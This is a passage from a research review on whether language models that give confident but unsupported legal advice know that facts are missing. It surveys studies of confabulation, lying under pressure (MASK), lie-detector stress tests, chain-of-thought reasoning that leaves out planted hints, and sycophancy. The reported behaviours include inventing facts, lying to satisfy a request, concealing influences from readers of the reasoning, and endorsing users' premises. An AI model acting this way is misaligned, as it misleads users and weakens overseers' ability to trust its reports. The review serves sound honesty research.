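The sentence misleads the employer by suggesting that consistent enforcement is an established fact. Even if the model knew about the gap, the sentence would not be a plain lie about the company, because the model has no access to the attendance records and so can't believe that enforcement was inconsistent.

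*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) distinguishes whether an output is true from whether the model refuses or makes something up. Truth is a relation between the text and the world, and a model need not represent that relation. But the model itself decides whether to refuse or make something up, so its internal computation must encode that decision somehow. The company's records are outside the prompt, but the prompt alone is enough to establish that it doesn't mention them.

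### Evidence that models notice gaps

Models appear not to detect some gaps in the information they are given. In examples from *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 received mathematics problems with no stated goal. It made up a goal in the first paragraph of its reasoning and then solved the resulting problem.

Asking a model whether information is missing does not always help. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) tested whether models that handle both images and text can tell when one is missing. On one dataset, two small Gemma 4 models called 24.1% of the inputs insufficient, but restoring the missing material changed 78.4% of their answers. So in at least 54% of cases, they called an input sufficient even though the missing material would have changed their answer.

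Evidence for unchecked gaps comes from models that grade their own work. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet reviewed its solutions in a separate session and flagged an illogical step in all 13 solutions confirmed to contain one. But it also flagged 40 of the other 56, so much of its success came from flagging most solutions. Anyone who asks a model what the attendance answer assumed therefore also needs to ask the same about an answer to the complete factory question, as a comparison.

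The best-known evidence on gaps a model knows about comes from *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*. Five reasoning models were told to use only the information in each mathematics problem, add no assumptions and reply "I don't know" if something was missing. On one set of unsolvable problems, they did so only 17% to 54% of the time. One model made up a $9.99 handling charge to complete a sum.

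The researchers then interrupted the models' reasoning at intervals and asked for an answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had been repeating the same reasoning, it answered "I don't know" at one of these points. Some models that eventually made up an answer would also have answered "I don't know" if stopped earlier. The researchers also trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal numbers. By the end of the reasoning, most probes distinguished solvable problems from unsolvable ones with over 80% accuracy.

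"Err knowingly" is still a strong claim to make from these results. Repeated interruptions give a model many chances to say "I don't know". The researchers also asked the models to explain why each problem was unanswerable, which told the models that it was. A probe can also find information that the model never uses.

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested how well such signals generalize by training probes on one set of mathematics problems and applying them to another. Given one complete and one incomplete problem, the probes ranked the incomplete one as less answerable 77% to 97% of the time. A classifier that used only the words in the problem failed on closely matched pairs, so the probes must have relied on more than vocabulary.

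The signal was much less useful in conversations where the user revealed facts one message at a time. Probes trained on single questions classified the information as sufficient one or two messages too early in 74% to 98% of conversations. Probes trained on conversations did no better than a classifier given only the user's words. Legal advice often resembles these conversations more than it resembles a mathematics problem. Kamiński and colleagues also did not test whether changing the signal changed the answers, so their results can't show that it influences what a model writes.

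The attendance sentence would be a hard case for a probe. According to *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), internal signals mainly reflect whether a model is recalling learned associations, and a false statement built on familiar associations looks much like a true one. The invented sentence about consistent enforcement is built on such an association. Internal signals can also add little to what the output already shows. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding them improved a detector's score by less than half a point out of 100 on one task and by 3 to 6 points on another.

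### Unused ability or general caution

In the Colorado experiment, telling models not to assume facts made them defer much more often, but GPT 5.2 also got fewer complete cases right. So the instruction probably worked partly by getting models to use an ability they already had and partly by making them more cautious in general.

The experiment by Kamiński and colleagues gives a rough way to separate the two. Half of its 2,368 single questions were unanswerable, so a model that refused every question would have scored 50%. Without special instructions, four models responded correctly 32% to 43% of the time. A one-line instruction to abstain raised this to between 58% and 66%. Indiscriminate refusal cannot explain scores above 50%, so the models must have distinguished some answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The instruction also worked better than a system that used the models' internal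 signals to decide when to withhold answers, which scored 52% to 61%.

These gains show that the models could detect at least some of the gaps. They don't show whether the models had already detected them without the instruction, because an instruction could either make a model look for a gap or let it report one it had already detected.

### Tests that separate lying from error

A model that states a falsehood may simply be mistaken. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares what a model states under pressure with what it answers without that pressure. It defines lying as making a statement that differs from the model's belief, with the intent that someone accept the statement as true.

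Each of the 1,500 examples has a pressure prompt, such as a request for a press statement that would benefit from a false figure. The researchers also ask about the same fact neutrally, three times, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. They count the answers as a belief only if they are consistent. Another model extracts the claim from each response, and a program compares the claims. The automated verdicts matched human labels on 86.4% of a validation sample.

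Among ten prominent models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6% of the examples, and Grok 2 most often, in 63.0%. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but tended to lie more. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its answer matched the benchmark's verdict 83.6% of the time. These models date from early 2025 or before, and a model's honesty score can change without the model learning anything new. For example, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) raised Llama-3.3-70B's share of honest answers from 53.6% to 81.2% by adjusting its internal activations as it wrote.

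The attendance answer would probably pass this test. If asked neutrally whether the company enforces its policy evenly, a sensible model would answer "I don't know". MASK classifies that as "no belief", a category it never counts as lying. MASK also excludes deception by omission, such as failing to mention that protected leave could matter.

A tester could adapt the method by asking the model several times whether the employer's message describes how the company treated other late employees, rather than asking about the company itself. If the model consistently answers no but its advice treats the matter as settled, the answers and the advice conflict. The conflict would show that the model can tell the fact is missing, but not whether it noticed this when it wrote the advice. The tester would also need separate evidence of intent, because the employer's plain question lacks the evidence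 that MASK builds into its scenarios.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) has similar limits. It defines a model's "default belief" as the answer its ordinary assistant persona gives consistently in five attempts, and keeps only questions on which that answer is correct. This excludes questions about one company's private records, for which the model has no such answer.

*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) measures a model's belief in an answer separately from its commitment, which is how confidently it would defend that answer. When three models gave false answers on request, their average belief in those answers was between 0.05 and 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their commitment was between 0.21 and 0.52. A firm "Yes, this dismissal is lawful" is therefore weak evidence that the model rates the claim as likely.

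*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) judges whether a response is appropriate given the information available, without assessing what the model believes. Some of its questions ask for a value that a supplied document does not contain. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* also classifies only behavior, and distinguishes a model that invents a premise without saying so from one that states its assumption. Either approach would catch the sentence about enforcement, but neither could show which of the three cases produced it.

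### What written reasoning can reveal

A model might write in its reasoning, "The employer hasn't mentioned other late employees, but I'll assume it was consistent", and then give a confident answer without stating that assumption. This would be the clearest evidence that the model knew a fact was missing, but its strength depends on whether the written reasoning reflects what led to the answer.

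Researchers usually test this by planting a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is C, and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews experiments in which older models justified the planted answer at length and almost never mentioned the hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the test on 12 open reasoning models. When a hint influenced an answer, the reasoning acknowledged it 39.7% to 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was 53.9% for hints that appealed to a user's or expert's opinion. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports 43.6% for hints of that type.

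In a second analysis, Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the reasoning with the answer that a user would see:

| Where the hint appeared | Share of 10,506 influenced answers |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and visible answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning but in none of its 819 visible answers, so a user who reads only the answer can miss something the model wrote in its reasoning. But the models disclosed deferring to a professor relatively often, mentioning it in both the reasoning and the answer 58.8% of the time. The analysis also relied on ordinary keywords such as "source" and "pattern", which are more likely to appear by chance in thousands of words of reasoning than in a short answer.

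*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) found that in models that handle images and text, the reasoning and the answer were nearly always either both sycophantic or both not, with an average gap of 1.39% in single exchanges. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding, but the two are compatible because an answer can follow from sycophantic reasoning without mentioning the cue that started it.

If a model's reasoning doesn't mention an assumption, that is much weaker evidence of dishonesty than an explicit remark would be. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) shows that reasoning can also leave out an influence nobody planted, using behavior that readers could not predict from the reasoning. Tools for inspecting models' internals did no better than reading the transcript.

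An explicit remark about the missing fact is stronger evidence, but some models raise such doubts routinely. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) found that most reasoning models raised the possibility early that an incomplete problem was unsolvable, but rarely declined to answer. A tester should check whether the remark also appears when the facts are complete.

### What models assume about the user

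Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, asked models what they assume. These assumptions concern what the user wants, such as reassurance or objective information, not the facts of a case. The models either described the user in their own words or scored nine qualities from 0 to 1, including whether the user was seeking validation and whether the user was right.

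On personal dilemmas, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the models' descriptions. Cheng and colleagues then trained probes to predict the scores from the internal numbers of two Llama models, and adjusted those numbers in the directions the probes had found. Strengthening the assumption that a user wanted emotional support, for example, made the answers more validating, and weakening it made them less so. The studies of missing information lack this kind of causal test. However, Cheng and colleagues caution that the directions might capture related features of language instead of one distinct assumption.

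The method had only weak effects on factual questions and on medical questions with false premises, perhaps because changing what a model assumes about a user cannot give it knowledge it lacks. Unexpectedly, the models gave vaguer answers when they were made to treat users as more interested in objectivity.

For messages that implicitly sought validation, 94% of survey responses in the same study indicated that the writer wanted emotional support or reassurance from another person. The figure was 58% when people imagined sending the same messages to an AI. This suggests that the assumptions come from training on human conversation, which may lead models to offer more comfort than their users want.

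In the packer's case, the method could show whether a model treats "Can we lawfully let her go?" as a request for approval. Researchers could extend the method by asking the model to list what it assumes about the company, but the study did not test this. Asking could also change the behavior being measured, because eliciting assumptions sometimes made the next answer more sycophantic.

### What developers ask of their models

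Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should be calibrated and open about its confidence, share relevant information by default, and be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". It counts false impressions as deception if Claude creates them intentionally, even through technically true statements or selective framing. These rules cover sincere assertions, so an answer given within a framework that is clear from the context is not a lie. The constitution also warns against needless caveats.

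OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 editions, prohibits misleading users, including by "lying by omission", or deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. Under it, models should express uncertainty when it matters. If a request is unclear, a model should usually give a useful answer and state its assumptions, ask a question, or do both. The Model Spec ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

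In all three cases, the attendance answer is more confident than either document allows, because nothing in the employer's message supports the certainty of "Yes, this dismissal is lawful". The answer could count as deception only if the model knew the fact was missing, because one document requires intent and the other requires deliberate withholding. Writing "Assuming you apply the policy to everyone in the same way" would turn the invented fact into a stated assumption, but the employer would still need to know why it matters and which records to check.

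OpenAI's ranking works less well for missing facts. If the company happens to have been consistent, the confident "yes" ranks above the conditional answer, although the model had no better grounds for it. Using the ranking to grade individual answers would therefore reward lucky guesses. It still makes sense as a list of outcomes, because a model that can't predict which outcome it will get has to allow for the worst one.

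### Whether "honesty" and "sycophancy" are the right words

Both documents use the vocabulary of human character. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object to the word "sycophant". In ancient Athens, it described people who made false accusations for personal gain, and it still implies a motive. They also found that none of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceive the models' behavior as sycophantic. They recommend terms such as "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment" for research that does not measure this.

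*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) supports the doubt about motives. Parikh asked 106 models about everyday choices, such as whether to name a cat Luna. Compared with a neutral question, 35 models agreed significantly less when asked "Luna is the better choice, right?" When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" before the neutral question, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. GPT-5.6-Luna agreed 28 points less in the first case and 48 points more in the second. A model that wanted to please should have agreed more in both cases, because the user revealed a preference in both. The models' agreement seems to depend more on the form of the request than on a general wish to please, at least when they can only answer yes or no.

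Li and colleagues (May 2026) still use the word "sycophancy" but define it without reference to motive. Their definition covers "premise endorsement", in which a model builds on a user's flawed assumption without examining it. They have tried the scheme on only 48 items so far, but it suits legal advice better than a test of what users perceive, because an employer who likes the answer is unlikely to notice that it flatters the company.

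"Honesty" raises a harder problem because lying requires a belief, and Ren and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still dispute whether models have any. They defend the term by arguing that models answer related questions consistently and use the same facts across tasks, and that larger models do so more reliably. This argument makes it reasonable to say a model lies when it states a poverty rate that it contradicts whenever someone asks neutrally. The argument applies poorly to the packer's employer, because the model has no consistent view of the employer's records to contradict.

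Calling the attendance answer "unsupported" or "misleading" requires no theory of what a model believes. The question of honesty still matters, though, because the three cases call for different remedies. A list of legal requirements could help a model that overlooks the gap, and an instruction to check could be enough for one that would find it if it looked. If a model has already registered the gap but doesn't mention it, the developer needs to change what training rewards.
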